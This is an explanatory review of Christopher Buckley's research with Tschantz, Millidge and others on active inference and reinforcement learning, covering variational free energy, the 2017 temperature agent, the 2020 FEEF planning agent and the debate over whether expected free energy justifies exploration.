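# Christopher Buckley's work on active inference and reinforcement learning

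## Background and the 2017 review: perception and action as one minimisation

Christopher L. Buckley joined the University of Sussex as a lecturer in 2014 and became professor of neural computation there in 2022, according to the Buckley Lab's research team page. Since 2017, he has worked with Alexander Tschantz, Beren Millidge, Anil Seth and others on how active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, relates to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. Tschantz and Seth also worked at Sussex, and Millidge spent a year there as their guest, according to the acknowledgements in the thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021).

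### Reward, surprisal and free energy

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent receives a number, the reward, as it acts, and training adjusts its actions to maximise the expected sum of rewards. An engineer who wants a heater to hold a room at 20 degrees could set the reward each minute to the negative of the gap between the room's temperature and 20. The reward alone then defines the goal. The agent may also learn a model of how the room warms up, but many RL agents work without one.

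Active inference is the theory that agents act so as to make their observations fit a model that already contains their preferences. The model in question is a generative model: a probability distribution p(s, o) over hidden states of the world, s, and the observations they cause, o. It has two factors. The prior p(s) is the probability of each state before any observation arrives, and the likelihood p(o | s) is the probability of each observation in a given state. For the heater, s would be the true temperature of the room and o the reading on a noisy thermometer. Given a reading, Bayes' rule turns the model into a posterior belief:

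p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

Computing the denominator, p(o), requires summing over every state that could have produced the reading, which is intractable for most realistic models.

The negative logarithm of the same quantity, −ln p(o), is the surprisal of the observation. It is zero for an observation that the model makes certain, and it grows as the observation becomes less probable. (The word refers to how atypical an observation is under a model, not to a feeling.) An agent that cannot compute p(o) cannot compute its surprisal either, but it can compute an upper bound. Let q(s) be any provisional belief about the hidden state. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to another distribution is the average, under q, of the difference between their logarithms; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Between q and the posterior it is

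KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) = average under q of (ln q(s) − ln p(s | o)).

Since p(s | o) equals p(s, o) / p(o), one can take ln p(o) out of the average:

KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) = F + ln p(o), where F = average under q of (ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)).

F is the variational free energy. It contains only the provisional belief and the model, both of which the agent has. Because the divergence on the left is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprisal, −ln p(o), and the gap between them is the error in the agent's belief.

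To illustrate the bound, suppose a heater is on or off with equal probability, and a thermometer shows "warm" with probability 0.8 if it is on and 0.2 if it is off. A warm reading then has probability 0.5 and a surprisal of about 0.69. An agent that sees the reading and stays at even odds has a free energy of about 0.92. If it moves to the posterior, which gives the heater a 0.8 probability of being on, its free energy drops to the surprisal of 0.69. No other belief gives a lower value, so only a more probable observation could reduce it further.

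### Friston's principle in a single notation

The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a theory of the brain, and later of living things in general, on this bound. According to the free energy principle, an organism survives only while it stays in the conditions typical of its kind, as a fish stays in water. It must therefore keep its surprisal low, but it cannot evaluate surprisal, so it lowers free energy instead. Perception lowers F by changing the belief q, and action lowers it by changing the observation o. Friston and others have used this idea to develop accounts of attention, memory, value, motor control and some Freudian concepts.

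By the mid-2010s, the mathematics of the free energy principle was scattered across a decade of papers with changing notation. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) wrote out the most widely used implementation from beginning to end. They also built a complete agent, with code short enough to fit in an appendix, because earlier simulations had often relied on ready-made toolboxes that hid the workings. Finally, they aimed to make the assumptions explicit. They expressly declined to judge the principle's larger claims, but wanted to make them easier to evaluate.

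Buckley and colleagues call the belief q(s) the "recognition density" and the model p(s, o) the "generative density". The belief could have any shape, and finding the best one is also intractable. They therefore adopt the Laplace approximation, which takes q to be a Gaussian with mean μ, narrow enough that −ln p(s, o) is approximately quadratic across its width. A Taylor expansion around μ then removes the need to average over q. The best variance for q is the inverse of the curvature of −ln p(s, o) at μ. Without the term that contains this variance, F reduces to −ln p(μ, o), the negative log of the model at a single point. In the proposed brain mechanism, neural activity encodes μ.

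The model still needs a form. In the simplest case the agent assumes that its observation is some function g of the state plus Gaussian noise of variance vₒ, and that the state itself fluctuates around a fixed value m with variance vₛ. Up to constants, the free energy becomes

F = (o − g(μ))² / 2vₒ + (μ − m)² / 2vₛ.

Each squared term is a prediction error. The first compares the observation with what the current belief predicts, and the second compares the belief with what the prior predicts. The variances weight the errors, so an error on a noisy channel counts for little. Predictive coding uses this same calculation. It is the theory that higher areas of the cortex send predictions down and lower areas send the errors back.

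It remains to minimise F. The belief slides down its gradient, and so does the action a:

dμ/dt = −κ ∂F/∂μ

da/dt = −κₐ (do/da) (∂F/∂o)

Here κ and κₐ are learning rates. F depends on action only through the observation, so the second equation needs the factor do/da, the rate at which the observation changes with action. Buckley and colleagues call knowledge of this factor an inverse model, and the agent must have it before it can act.

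### How a prior belief does the work of a goal

In a one-variable example with g(μ) = μ, the thermometer reads 30, the agent's prior expectation is 20, and both variances are 1. The free energy is then F = (30 − μ)²/2 + (μ − 20)²/2. Gradient descent on the belief stops at μ = 25, halfway between evidence and expectation, where each error is 5 and F = 12.5 + 12.5 = 25. Under this model a reading has mean 20 and variance 2, so the surprisal of a reading of 30 is also 10²/4 = 25, ignoring constants. Perception cannot reduce the free energy further, because free energy is an upper bound on surprisal and the two are now equal.

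Only action can now reduce the free energy further. At μ = 25 the derivative of F with respect to the reading is 30 − 25 = 5, so lowering the reading lowers F, and an agent that can cool the room will do so. As the reading falls, the belief stays halfway between the reading and 20. At a reading of 24, the belief is 22 and the free energy is 4. When the reading reaches 20, both errors vanish and F is 0. The agent has only an expectation of 20 degrees that the evidence does not fully override, which an observer would describe as wanting 20 degrees.

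That refusal depends on the variances. If the prior variance is 100 instead of 1, the belief moves to about 29.9, the free energy is already down to about 0.5, and the push towards action shrinks from 5 to 0.1. The agent has in effect accepted that the room is hot. So the prior variance sets the strength of the goal, much as the scale of a reward does in RL, but it also sets how far the agent misjudges the present temperature. A reward function keeps these separate, so an RL agent can know that the room is at 30 and still prefer 20.

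### The temperature agent

The simulated agent in the review works the same way, with time added. It sits on a line with a heat source at the origin. The temperature at position x is T(x) = T₀/(x² + 1). In the published code, T₀ is 100 and the agent starts at x = 2, where the temperature is 20. Its target temperature is 4. It senses the local temperature o and its rate of change o′, each with a little noise, and controls only its own velocity a.

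Because the agent models change, its belief has three parts, known as generalised coordinates: the temperature μ, its rate of change μ′ and its acceleration μ″. The goal enters through the assumed dynamics, μ′ = −μ + 4 plus noise, which mean that the agent expects the temperature around it to drift to 4 even if it does nothing. In fact, if the agent stands still on this line, the temperature stays at 20. Buckley and colleagues point out that this mismatch makes the agent move, since it has to act to bring the environment into line with the model.

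The free energy is half the sum of four squared errors, each divided by its variance:

- o − μ, the error in the sensed temperature
- o′ − μ′, the error in the sensed rate of change
- μ′ + μ − 4, the departure of the belief from the expected drift towards 4
- μ″ + μ′, the corresponding departure one derivative higher

Velocity directly affects only the sensed rate of change, which equals the local slope of the temperature, dT/dx, times a. The rule for action therefore contains a single error:

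da/dt = −κₐ (dT/dx) (o′ − μ′) / v

where v is the variance attached to that error.

Buckley and colleagues first held the agent still. When they made the sensory variances several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the model, the belief settled on the true temperature of 20, and the expectation of 4 had no visible effect. With equal variances, it settled between 4 and 20. They then ran the equal-variance agent with action switched on at time 25 out of 100. Until then, the agent expected cooling but sensed none, so o′ − μ′ was positive. Because the slope dT/dx is negative on the agent's side of the source, the action rule then moved it away from the heat until the temperature was 4, which by the formula happens at x ≈ 4.9. The sensed and believed temperatures now matched the desired one. The free energy, which perception had already reduced, fell a second time, but it did not do so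 in the comparison run without action.

The simulation is modest evidence. It shows that the equations work together and that one quantity can drive both belief and movement. Buckley and colleagues did not compare the agent with an ordinary feedback controller or an RL agent. They also hard-wired the hardest part of the task, the true slope of the temperature at the agent's position, into the rule for action. An RL agent would have to learn by trial and error which way is colder.

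### Assumptions, and action without curiosity

The review ends by discussing the framework's assumptions. Because the agent's belief is a narrow Gaussian, the agent represents one best estimate and no alternatives. Buckley and colleagues think the variances in the model still express uncertainty, but they note that roboticists have long used richer distributions with several peaks, and they leave open whether Gaussians suffice for real sensing and movement. Gradient descent may get stuck in a local minimum or converge too slowly to be useful, and the theory does not set the learning rates, which considerably affect behaviour. Generalised coordinates require the noise to be smooth enough to differentiate and the interactions between derivatives to be linear. The signal is probably small and noisy beyond the second derivative, so it is unclear how useful the higher orders are.

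The inverse model is generally a strong requirement. Friston argues that the brain needs it only for proprioception, the sense of the body's own position, where simple reflexes can cancel the errors. The temperature agent makes no such distinction between senses. Behaviour is also extremely sensitive to the variances. An agent could in theory adjust them by minimising free energy too, but Buckley and colleagues find it "far from clear" how that would work in complex behaviour. The agent also needs priors. In a hierarchical model, each level can take its prior from the level above, and Buckley and colleagues derive equations by which such an agent could learn both its parameters and its variances on slower timescales, but do not simulate them. They observe that the builders of most existing active inference models had to write the model of the world by hand, and they name agents that learn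 one as a goal for later work.

Buckley and colleagues treat action purely as control and deliberately leave out exploration, which is the review's largest omission. They mention other researchers' proposal that an agent might act as an experimenter does, to find out which of several models of its environment is right, but they do not pursue it. The free energy in their equations depends on the present observation and the present belief, and it falls when an action brings the observation closer to expectation. If the temperature agent did not know the slope of the temperature, its objective would give it no reason to step left just to see what happens. The agent also does not compare sequences of future actions. RL researchers have always had to deal with both exploration and delayed consequences, and Buckley's later papers address them by having agents plan ahead and value the information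 that a plan will bring.

### The dispute over the physics

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) distinguishes two phases in the principle's development. In the first, the argument from survival to low free energy was heuristic. In the second, after about 2013, Friston and colleagues tried to derive the principle from the physics of random dynamical systems. This more ambitious version covers any system that holds a steady state away from equilibrium and has a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states which, once known, make inside and outside statistically independent. It claims that the internal states of such a system behave as if they inferred the external ones. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, including Tschantz and Buckley, tested the derivation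 on the simplest suitable systems, weakly coupled linear equations with noise. They found that a boundary of sensors and actuators between inside and outside does not by itself produce a Markov blanket. A further condition, on the circulating flows that keep a system out of equilibrium, held only when agent and environment influenced each other symmetrically, which is unusual for living things. Their most serious objection is that the derivation equates the rate of change of an average state with the average rate of change. The second quantity discards the system's history and can be badly misleading. In one two-variable example, the system spirals in towards a point while its average flow indicates movement away. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that active inference models do not depend entirely on this derivation, but the models draw much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support"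 from it.

The published replies concede much of the criticism. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, call the results accurate and trace the confusion of the two averages to misleading notation in core papers. They deny that the principle ever needed the equation, and add that it does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. This defence protects the principle from the counterexamples, but it also means the principle tells us less about what a particular system will do. Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, agrees that internal states do not in general follow the free energy gradient, but finds the critics' conditions too strict, because in a three-variable linear system removing the circulating coupling between boundary and environment was enough. Heins and Da Costa (2022),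 in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, also grant that sparse connections do not guarantee a blanket, but argue that blankets become likely in large systems whose parts interact only locally. They leave to future work whether real systems are like that. Heins then worked with two of the critics on *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022), which examined a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (a standard model of chaos) and a network of interacting binary units. Sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either, and in the network, distance from equilibrium appeared to correlate with distance from having a blanket.

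## The 2020 agent: preferred outcomes in place of reward, and exploration by information gain

The temperature agent of 2017 reacted to the present without planning ahead. Other active inference agents did plan, but mostly in toy worlds with a few discrete states. These agents list every policy, meaning every sequence of future actions up to some horizon, and score each one. Four possible actions give 64 policies over three steps and about 10¹⁸ over thirty. If the actions are continuous, like the torque on a robot's joint, there are infinitely many policies. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Cullen and colleagues applied active inference to a scenario from the video game Doom in 2018, but first had to reduce the game to eight discrete states.

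*Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) replaced the list of policies with tools from model-based RL, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose between them. The agent learned a neural network model of its environment, with a probability distribution over the network's weights to represent its uncertainty. It searched for good policies by sampling them and scoring each by expected free energy, the standard planning objective of active inference. Expected free energy combines predicted reward with information gain, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change from the observations a policy brings.

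Tschantz and colleagues tested exploration and control separately. For exploration they used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain the momentum to climb the other. Over 100 epochs, the agent visited more combinations of position and speed than either an agent that pursued only reward or one that also added random noise to its actions. For control they used an inverted pendulum and a simulated one-legged hopper, and compared the agent with DDPG, a model-free method that learns what to do from reward without predicting consequences. Averaged over five independent runs with different random seeds, the agent did well within 100 epochs, with about a tenth of the experience DDPG needed.

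In the control tests, however, they removed both the information gain and the distribution over weights, because the rewards gave enough guidance. This left a planner that maximised predicted reward. Its advantage over DDPG is evidence for planning with a learned model, which RL researchers were already doing. They conceded that relating the two fields "by itself offers little practical benefit", but expected two ideas from active inference to be useful: treating reward as a probability, and deriving exploration and reward seeking from one objective.

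### The free energy of the expected future

In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020), Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues drew two claims from these ideas. They claimed that a single objective can balance exploration against exploitation, the use of what the agent already knows to obtain reward, so designers need not add a separate exploration bonus. They also claimed that a probability distribution over outcomes is a more flexible goal than a scalar reward. Suppose a patrol robot should end up at each of two doors half the time. A preference distribution can give each door a probability of 0.5, and a robot that always goes to the same door then fails to match it. If the designer instead gives each door a fixed reward, no mixture of visits can earn more than always going to the better door.

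Their objective is the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). For a policy π, let q(o, s, θ | π) be the agent's joint prediction of the observations o it will receive, the states s it will pass through and the parameters θ of its model. Let p\*(o, s, θ) be a version of the model biased towards outcomes that the agent prefers. Then

FEEF(π) = KL(q(o, s, θ | π) ‖ p\*(o, s, θ)).

Unlike variational free energy, the FEEF also averages over observations, because they lie in the future.

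The agent also needs a distribution over policies, q(π). The full objective is the average FEEF under q(π) minus the entropy of q(π), a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. One can rewrite this as the KL divergence from q(π) to the distribution

exp(−FEEF(π)) / (sum of exp(−FEEF) over all policies)

plus a constant. The best q(π) is therefore that distribution, known as a softmax of the negative FEEF. If there are two policies with FEEFs of 1 and 2, it gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the objective comes to about 0.69. Putting all the probability on the better policy would give 1.

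To see why a low FEEF involves exploration, one has to split it. Tschantz and colleagues assume that the model is biased only about observations, so that p\*(o, s, θ) = p(s, θ | o) p\*(o), where p\*(o) is the preference distribution. They write the prediction as q(s, θ | π) q(o | s, θ, π) and replace the exact posterior p(s, θ | o) with the agent's own approximation, q(s, θ | o, π). The logarithms then separate into two parts:

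−FEEF(π) ≈ information gain − extrinsic term

information gain = average over predicted o of KL(q(s, θ | o, π) ‖ q(s, θ | π))

extrinsic term = average over predicted s and θ of KL(q(o | s, θ, π) ‖ p\*(o))

Information gain is the distance between what the agent would believe after the observations and what it believes now. The extrinsic term is the distance between predicted and preferred observations. A good policy makes the information gain large and the extrinsic term small. (The body of the paper prints this equation with both signs reversed, which would describe an agent that avoids both information and its goals. The derivation in the appendix has the signs given here.)

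A further result connects the FEEF to control as inference and related methods, which derive RL algorithms by treating the choice of actions as probabilistic inference. In broad terms, many of them minimise the divergence between predicted and preferred observations alone, and the FEEF is an upper bound on it:

FEEF(π) ≥ KL(q(o | π) ‖ p\*(o))

The FEEF compares states and parameters as well as observations, and the extra comparison can only add to the divergence. The added amount is the error in the agent's beliefs about s and θ after it receives the observations. If that error were zero, as the split above assumes, the two sides would be equal and the FEEF would rank policies as the older objective does.

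### From the objective to a working planner

In the experiments, the agent sees the true state of its environment and is uncertain only about the rewards and the dynamics. Because no states are hidden, the information gain reduces to what the agent would learn about θ, the parameters of the dynamics, by following a policy.

Tschantz and colleagues represent beliefs about θ with an ensemble of neural networks. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the change in state. The networks train on different batches of the agent's experience, and the algorithm treats them as samples from the agent's beliefs about θ. Their predictions tend to differ more in situations the agent has met less often. A separate network learns to predict the reward in each state.

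The agent begins with one episode of data from random actions. Before every later episode it retrains all its networks from scratch on everything collected so far. To choose an action, it runs the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling:

1. Draw 700 action sequences, each 30 steps long, from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Predict the course of each sequence with the ensemble and the reward model, and score it by its negative FEEF.
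3. Keep the 70 best sequences and refit the mean and variance of the Gaussian to them.
4. Repeat the sampling, scoring and refitting for seven rounds in all.

The agent then takes only the first action of the plan and searches again at the next step, so it evaluates 4,900 imagined sequences for each action. It never computes the softmax over policies. A Gaussian could not reproduce the shape of that distribution, but the agent needs only its peak.

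Most of these components already existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) had combined an ensemble of probabilistic networks with the cross-entropy method in a planner that maximised predicted reward, and had left exploration to future work. The 2020 agent adds the learned reward model and, more importantly, the new score.

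### What the preference distribution does in practice

The agent's preference distribution covers only reward. It is a Gaussian with a variance of 1, centred on the maximum reward available in the task. The reward model's prediction is also a Gaussian with a variance of 1, and the KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means. If the maximum reward is R and the predicted reward is r, the extrinsic term for one step is

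(R − r)² / 2.

With a maximum reward of 1, a predicted reward of 0.2 incurs a penalty of 0.32, and a predicted reward of 1 incurs none. If the reward is always 0 or 1 and the model predicts one or the other, each step without reward adds a penalty of 0.5, so the extrinsic term ranks plans just as total reward would. The rankings can differ when rewards are graded. A plan that falls short of the maximum by 0 and then by 2 earns the same total reward as one that falls short by 1 twice, but its penalty is 2 instead of 1. The extrinsic term therefore differs from ordinary reward seeking only in that it favours steady rewards over uneven ones and requires the designer to know the maximum in advance.

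The experiments therefore do not test the claim that preferences are more flexible than rewards. Millidge acknowledges in his thesis that this work made "extremely simplifying assumptions" to keep active inference close to RL, and he recommends that later work look for problems where the two differ. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues surveyed active inference agents built with deep learning in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), and found that several others had also reused the rewards of RL environments as preferences. They think this works well only where someone has carefully engineered the environment's reward, and they list the choice of preferences for artificial agents as unresolved for many practical applications.

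The choice of variance is also relevant to the claim about a single objective. RL researchers usually multiply an exploration bonus by a weight, which they have to tune. The FEEF has no such weight, but the preference variance sets the strength of the goal, as the prior variance did for the temperature agent. A larger variance shrinks the penalty for a shortfall in reward without changing the information gain, so the agent explores more. The designer therefore still sets the balance between reward and exploration, through the width of the preference distribution and the scale of the rewards. The program also differs from the derivation, because its extrinsic term scores predicted rewards and its information gain depends on predicted states, whereas in the derivation both terms concern the same observations. This makes the working agent close to a conventional one with a reward term and an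 exploration bonus.

### Measuring information gain with an ensemble

The information gain about θ, as defined above, would require the agent to work out how its beliefs would change after every imagined observation. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent quantity that is easier to estimate:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose the ensemble has two networks, and for some action one gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Each network's own prediction has an entropy of about 0.33 nats. The information gain is the difference, about 0.37 nats. The original definition gives the same answer. If the agent starts with equal confidence in the two networks and the event happens, its confidence in the first rises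 from 0.5 to 0.9, and the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one is 0.37 nats.

Now suppose both networks give the event a probability of 0.5, as they should for a fair coin. The average prediction still has an entropy of 0.69, but so does each network's prediction, so the information gain is zero and the agent has no reason to watch the coin. An agent that sought out events with a high predicted variance would prefer the coin, because a probability of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, while a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 has a variance of only 0.09.

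For continuous states, each network's entropy has an exact formula but the entropy of their average does not, so Tschantz and colleagues estimate it from the distances between neighbouring samples. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez had already derived the same difference of entropies in a 2018 RL paper, *Model-Based Active Exploration*, and used it to plan exploration with an ensemble. Their agent explored first and pursued reward afterwards, whereas the 2020 agent does both at once. Shyam and colleagues also tested the resistance to noise, on a chain of 50 states in which each action had its effect swapped at random in about half the states. Their agent tried every transition in about 15 episodes, while two established exploration methods had covered 40% after 60 episodes. When one end of the chain was made random, as a trap for agents attracted to noise, their agent slowed down but still explored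 the chain.

Later work has strengthened the case for this kind of bonus. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis proved in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that information-gain bonuses shrink to zero as an agent becomes certain of the dynamics and rewards, whereas a bonus for prediction error can persist forever in a noisy environment and keep distracting the agent from its task. The 2020 version adds up the gain step by step, so it wrongly gives full credit both times when a plan would meet the same unknown twice. The exploration reward in *CIG* (2026) accounts for what the earlier steps of a plan would already have revealed. It matched or outperformed every method it was compared with across twelve tasks, with and without random distractors.

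### Four tasks

Tschantz and colleagues ran the agent on tasks with rare rewards, frequent rewards and no rewards. They averaged the results over five seeds, or four for the task without rewards.

Mountain Car provides the best evidence that information gain helps exploration. The car receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so an agent that has never reached the goal has no reward to follow. The FEEF agent performed optimally after a single trial and kept reaching the goal consistently over 25 episodes of at most 200 steps. It was compared with a reward-only agent, which used the same algorithm without information gain, and with an agent that combined the extrinsic term with a bonus for the variance of predicted transitions. On average, neither explored well enough to perform well. A plot of the states visited in 20 episodes shows that the FEEF agent covered almost the whole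 range of positions and speeds, while the reward-only agent stayed where random actions could take it. These two agents differ in just one term, so comparing them isolates the effect of information gain. But the task is very small, with two state variables and one action.

Cup Catch also gives a reward only on success. The agent moves a cup to catch a ball attached to it, with eight state variables and two actions. Information gain brought no advantage in this task, as the FEEF agent and both comparison algorithms levelled off after around 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random movements catch the ball often enough for any of the three to learn. If so, directed exploration is worthwhile when rewards are hard to find by chance, which is not true of every task with sparse rewards.

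In Ant Maze, a simulated four-legged robot explores a maze without any reward and is scored on the share of the maze it covers. After 35 episodes, the FEEF agent had covered substantially more than an agent that acted at random. Random action is a weak baseline, since a legged robot that moves its joints at random hardly travels. The result shows that the agent can direct its exploration in a larger problem, but not that it explores better than other curious agents. Shyam and colleagues had already used a harder test in Ant Maze, with eight runs per method. They compared their planner with a variance-seeking planner and two reactive methods, which learn to return to surprising places only after finding them. Their planner reached the far end of the maze within 40 episodes, while the reactive methods got about halfway. The variance-seeking planner was slower than theirs but still well ahead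 of the reactive methods.

Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a plane, has the most demanding controls of the tasks with rewards, with 17 state variables and six actions. One version rewards running fast and the other rewards flipping over quickly, and both slightly penalize effort. The FEEF agent did substantially better on both versions than soft actor-critic, a strong model-free method of the time, had done after 100 episodes.

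This comparison cannot show that the FEEF is a better objective, because the two agents also differ in whether they plan with a learned model. Chua and colleagues had needed only an eighth of soft actor-critic's data on Half Cheetah with a planner that maximised reward and had no exploration term. Millidge's thesis attributes the 2020 result to the efficiency of model-based methods, and reports little improvement over model-based planners that maximise reward. Little improvement would be expected in a task where every movement already brings some reward or penalty to learn from.

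Both sides of the Half Cheetah comparison are now outdated. On the much harder Dog and Humanoid control tasks, the model-based method in *WIMLE* (2026) reached a normalised score of 0.90 after a million steps, against 0.07 for soft actor-critic. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) needed 57% fewer steps to match the final performance of another recent planner across two suites of control tasks.

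## 2020 to 2026: whether exploration follows from minimising free energy

The 2020 agent explored because its objective contained information gain. Friston and other proponents of active inference make the stronger claim that anything which obeys the free energy principle has to explore. They argue that everything in an organism that can change, including whatever selects its policies, changes so as to lower free energy. On this argument, an organism that obeys the principle must expect to pursue policies that will keep its free energy low. It does not yet have its future observations, so it minimises the free energy it expects. The standard formula for expected free energy (EFE) contains information gain, so the organism explores. RL researchers usually justify an exploration bonus by its results, but if the argument holds, active inference provides a justification that does not depend on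 them.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020, published in *Neural Computation* in 2021), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley investigated where the formula for expected free energy comes from. They accepted that an agent could minimise free energy into the future, but denied that this leads to expected free energy.

### Two candidates for future free energy

Variational free energy compares the agent's beliefs after an observation with its model, and it is an upper bound on surprisal. Millidge and colleagues required the same two properties of any extension to the future. Their candidate is the free energy of the future (FEF). With q for the agent's predictions and p\* for its model biased towards preferred observations, as in the FEEF,

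FEF(π) = average of (ln q(s | o) − ln p\*(o, s))

EFE(π) = average of (ln q(s | π) − ln p\*(o, s))

where both averages are under q(o, s | π). The formulas differ in one place. The FEF contains what the agent would believe after the observation, and the EFE contains what it believes beforehand. If the agent's posterior beliefs are accurate, the formulas split as follows, with p\*(o | s) standing for p\*(o, s) / q(s | π):

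FEF(π) = −(average of ln p\*(o | s)) + information gain

EFE(π) = −(average of ln p\*(o)) − information gain

The agent minimises these quantities, so information gain counts as a cost in the FEF and as a benefit in the EFE. The cost also occurs in ordinary variational free energy, where it keeps beliefs from moving too far to fit a single observation. Subtracting one definition from the other gives

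EFE(π) = FEF(π) − information gain.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term does not come from variational inference but "is present by construction".

The subtraction also means that the bound no longer holds for the EFE. The FEF is an upper bound on the expected surprisal of future observations under the agent's preferences, so lowering it pushes surprisal down. With accurate beliefs, the EFE is below that surprisal by exactly the information gain, and an agent can lower it by widening the gap. One could reply that the gap closes as the agent learns, because information gain shrinks to zero, and that early exploration may bring more preferred outcomes later. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a heuristic, but note that people defend ad hoc exploration bonuses in the same way. They also tried to derive the EFE as a bound by replacing the posterior beliefs in the usual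 derivation with the agent's prior beliefs. This gave the right expression, but averaged over the wrong distribution. Correcting this requires assuming either that observations are independent of hidden states or that observations never change beliefs, and both assumptions leave the agent nothing to infer. Schneider, in a thesis on simulated robotic manipulation, also found information seeking useful in sparse environments but doubted the mathematics behind the claim that active inference explains curiosity.

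As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues proposed the FEEF, the 2020 agent's objective. Its simple rationale is that an agent should act so that what it predicts matches what it wants. The FEEF uses an unbiased model for prediction and a separate biased one for goals, so the agent's preferences need not distort its predictions. Once an observation has arrived, the FEEF becomes variational free energy, so perception and planning can share an objective. This last step assumes that the agent has no preference about the observation it already has.

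They acknowledge that their analysis is in discrete time, whereas Friston first formulated the principle in continuous time, where a deeper connection might exist. They also acknowledge that it treats future time steps as separate. They suspect that optimal exploration, in which an agent gathers information now to use later, requires a model that connects the steps and includes learning.

### Whether to look

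A small example shows how the three objectives differ. A hidden state is left or right with equal probability, and the agent's preference distribution assigns probability 0.5 to each of two possible observations. If the agent looks, the observation reveals the state; otherwise, it receives one of the two observations at random. All its posterior beliefs are exact. Information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69, for looking and zero for not looking. In each cell of the table, the first number is the extrinsic term and the second is the contribution of information gain.

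| Objective (lower is better) | Look | Do not look |
|---|---|---|
| EFE | 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 | 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 |
| FEF | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 | 0.69 + 0 = 0.69 |
| FEEF | 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Only the EFE gives the agent a reason to look, so the paper's main conclusion holds that extending free energy into the future need not produce exploration. But two of its other statements need qualifying.

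The abstract describes the FEF as actively discouraging exploration, but in the example the FEF neither rewards nor penalises it. An observation that reveals the state is also one that the state predicts well, so the FEF's extrinsic term gains exactly what its information term loses. The paper's appendix shows that this holds in general, because with exact posteriors the FEF is just the expected surprisal under the preferences. An FEF agent therefore has no motive to seek or avoid exploration for its own sake.

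Millidge and colleagues also write that FEEF agents will "necessarily show identical epistemic behaviour" to EFE agents. The information gain terms are indeed identical, but the extrinsic terms differ, and in the example the difference cancels the incentive to look. With exact posteriors the FEEF equals its lower bound, the divergence between predicted and preferred observations:

FEEF(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ p\*(o)) = −(average of ln p\*(o)) − entropy of q(o | π)

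The agent thus gains from varied observations. By the identity that the 2020 agent used to measure information gain, their variety has two sources:

entropy of q(o | π) = information gain + average entropy of q(o | s)

The last term is noise, the variation that would remain if the agent knew the state. The agent gets 0.69 of information and no noise if it looks, and 0.69 of noise and no information if it doesn't. The paper counts the extra entropy term as a further exploratory drive, but a drive towards noise can compete with learning. The 2020 agent avoided this problem because its extrinsic term scored only predicted rewards, with a fixed variance, so noise in the states did not raise its score.

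The example also ends before the agent can use what it has learned. Suppose it next chooses a door, the reward is behind the door on the side of the hidden state, and the agent's preferences assign reward a probability of 0.9. If it looks and then opens the door indicated, the expected surprisal of the outcome is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it guesses, the expected surprisal is about 1.20. Even an FEF agent would now look, provided it can plan to choose the door based on what it observes. If it can only compare fixed sequences such as "look, then go left", each succeeds half the time, so looking still appears worthless.

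### Evidence and divergence objectives

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) later generalised the distinction in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, dividing objectives into two classes. An evidence objective maximises the average of ln p\*(o) over predicted observations. A divergence objective minimises KL(q(o | π) ‖ p\*(o)), and so also maximises the entropy of those observations. In his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge likens this to keeping future options open.

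To illustrate the difference, they took a preference distribution with two peaks, at 1 and 4, and fitted a predicted distribution to it. Under the evidence objective, the prediction collapsed to a spike at the higher peak. Under the divergence objective, it reproduced both peaks almost exactly. The two objectives coincide when the preferences form one very sharp peak, so exploration under the divergence objective depends on the agent having broad preferences.

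Most RL methods based on control as inference belong to the evidence class. They explore only by keeping their actions random, which is too slow in large problems with rare rewards. KL control, an older method, uses a divergence objective, but researchers had applied it only where the agent sees the full state and so has no hidden state to learn about.

The EFE is harder to classify. Millidge and colleagues show that it bounds either objective only under certain conditions, but they state one condition for the divergence objective the wrong way round. With exact posteriors, their equations imply

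EFE(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ p\*(o)) + average entropy of q(o | s).

The EFE is then a divergence objective with a penalty for noise, and for discrete observations it is never below the divergence. The penalty explains why the EFE agent looks while the FEEF agent is indifferent. Writing the EFE this way also makes it seem less arbitrary than writing it as "FEF minus information gain". But free energy bounds surprisal, the quantity in an evidence objective, so an agent still needs another reason to adopt a divergence objective.

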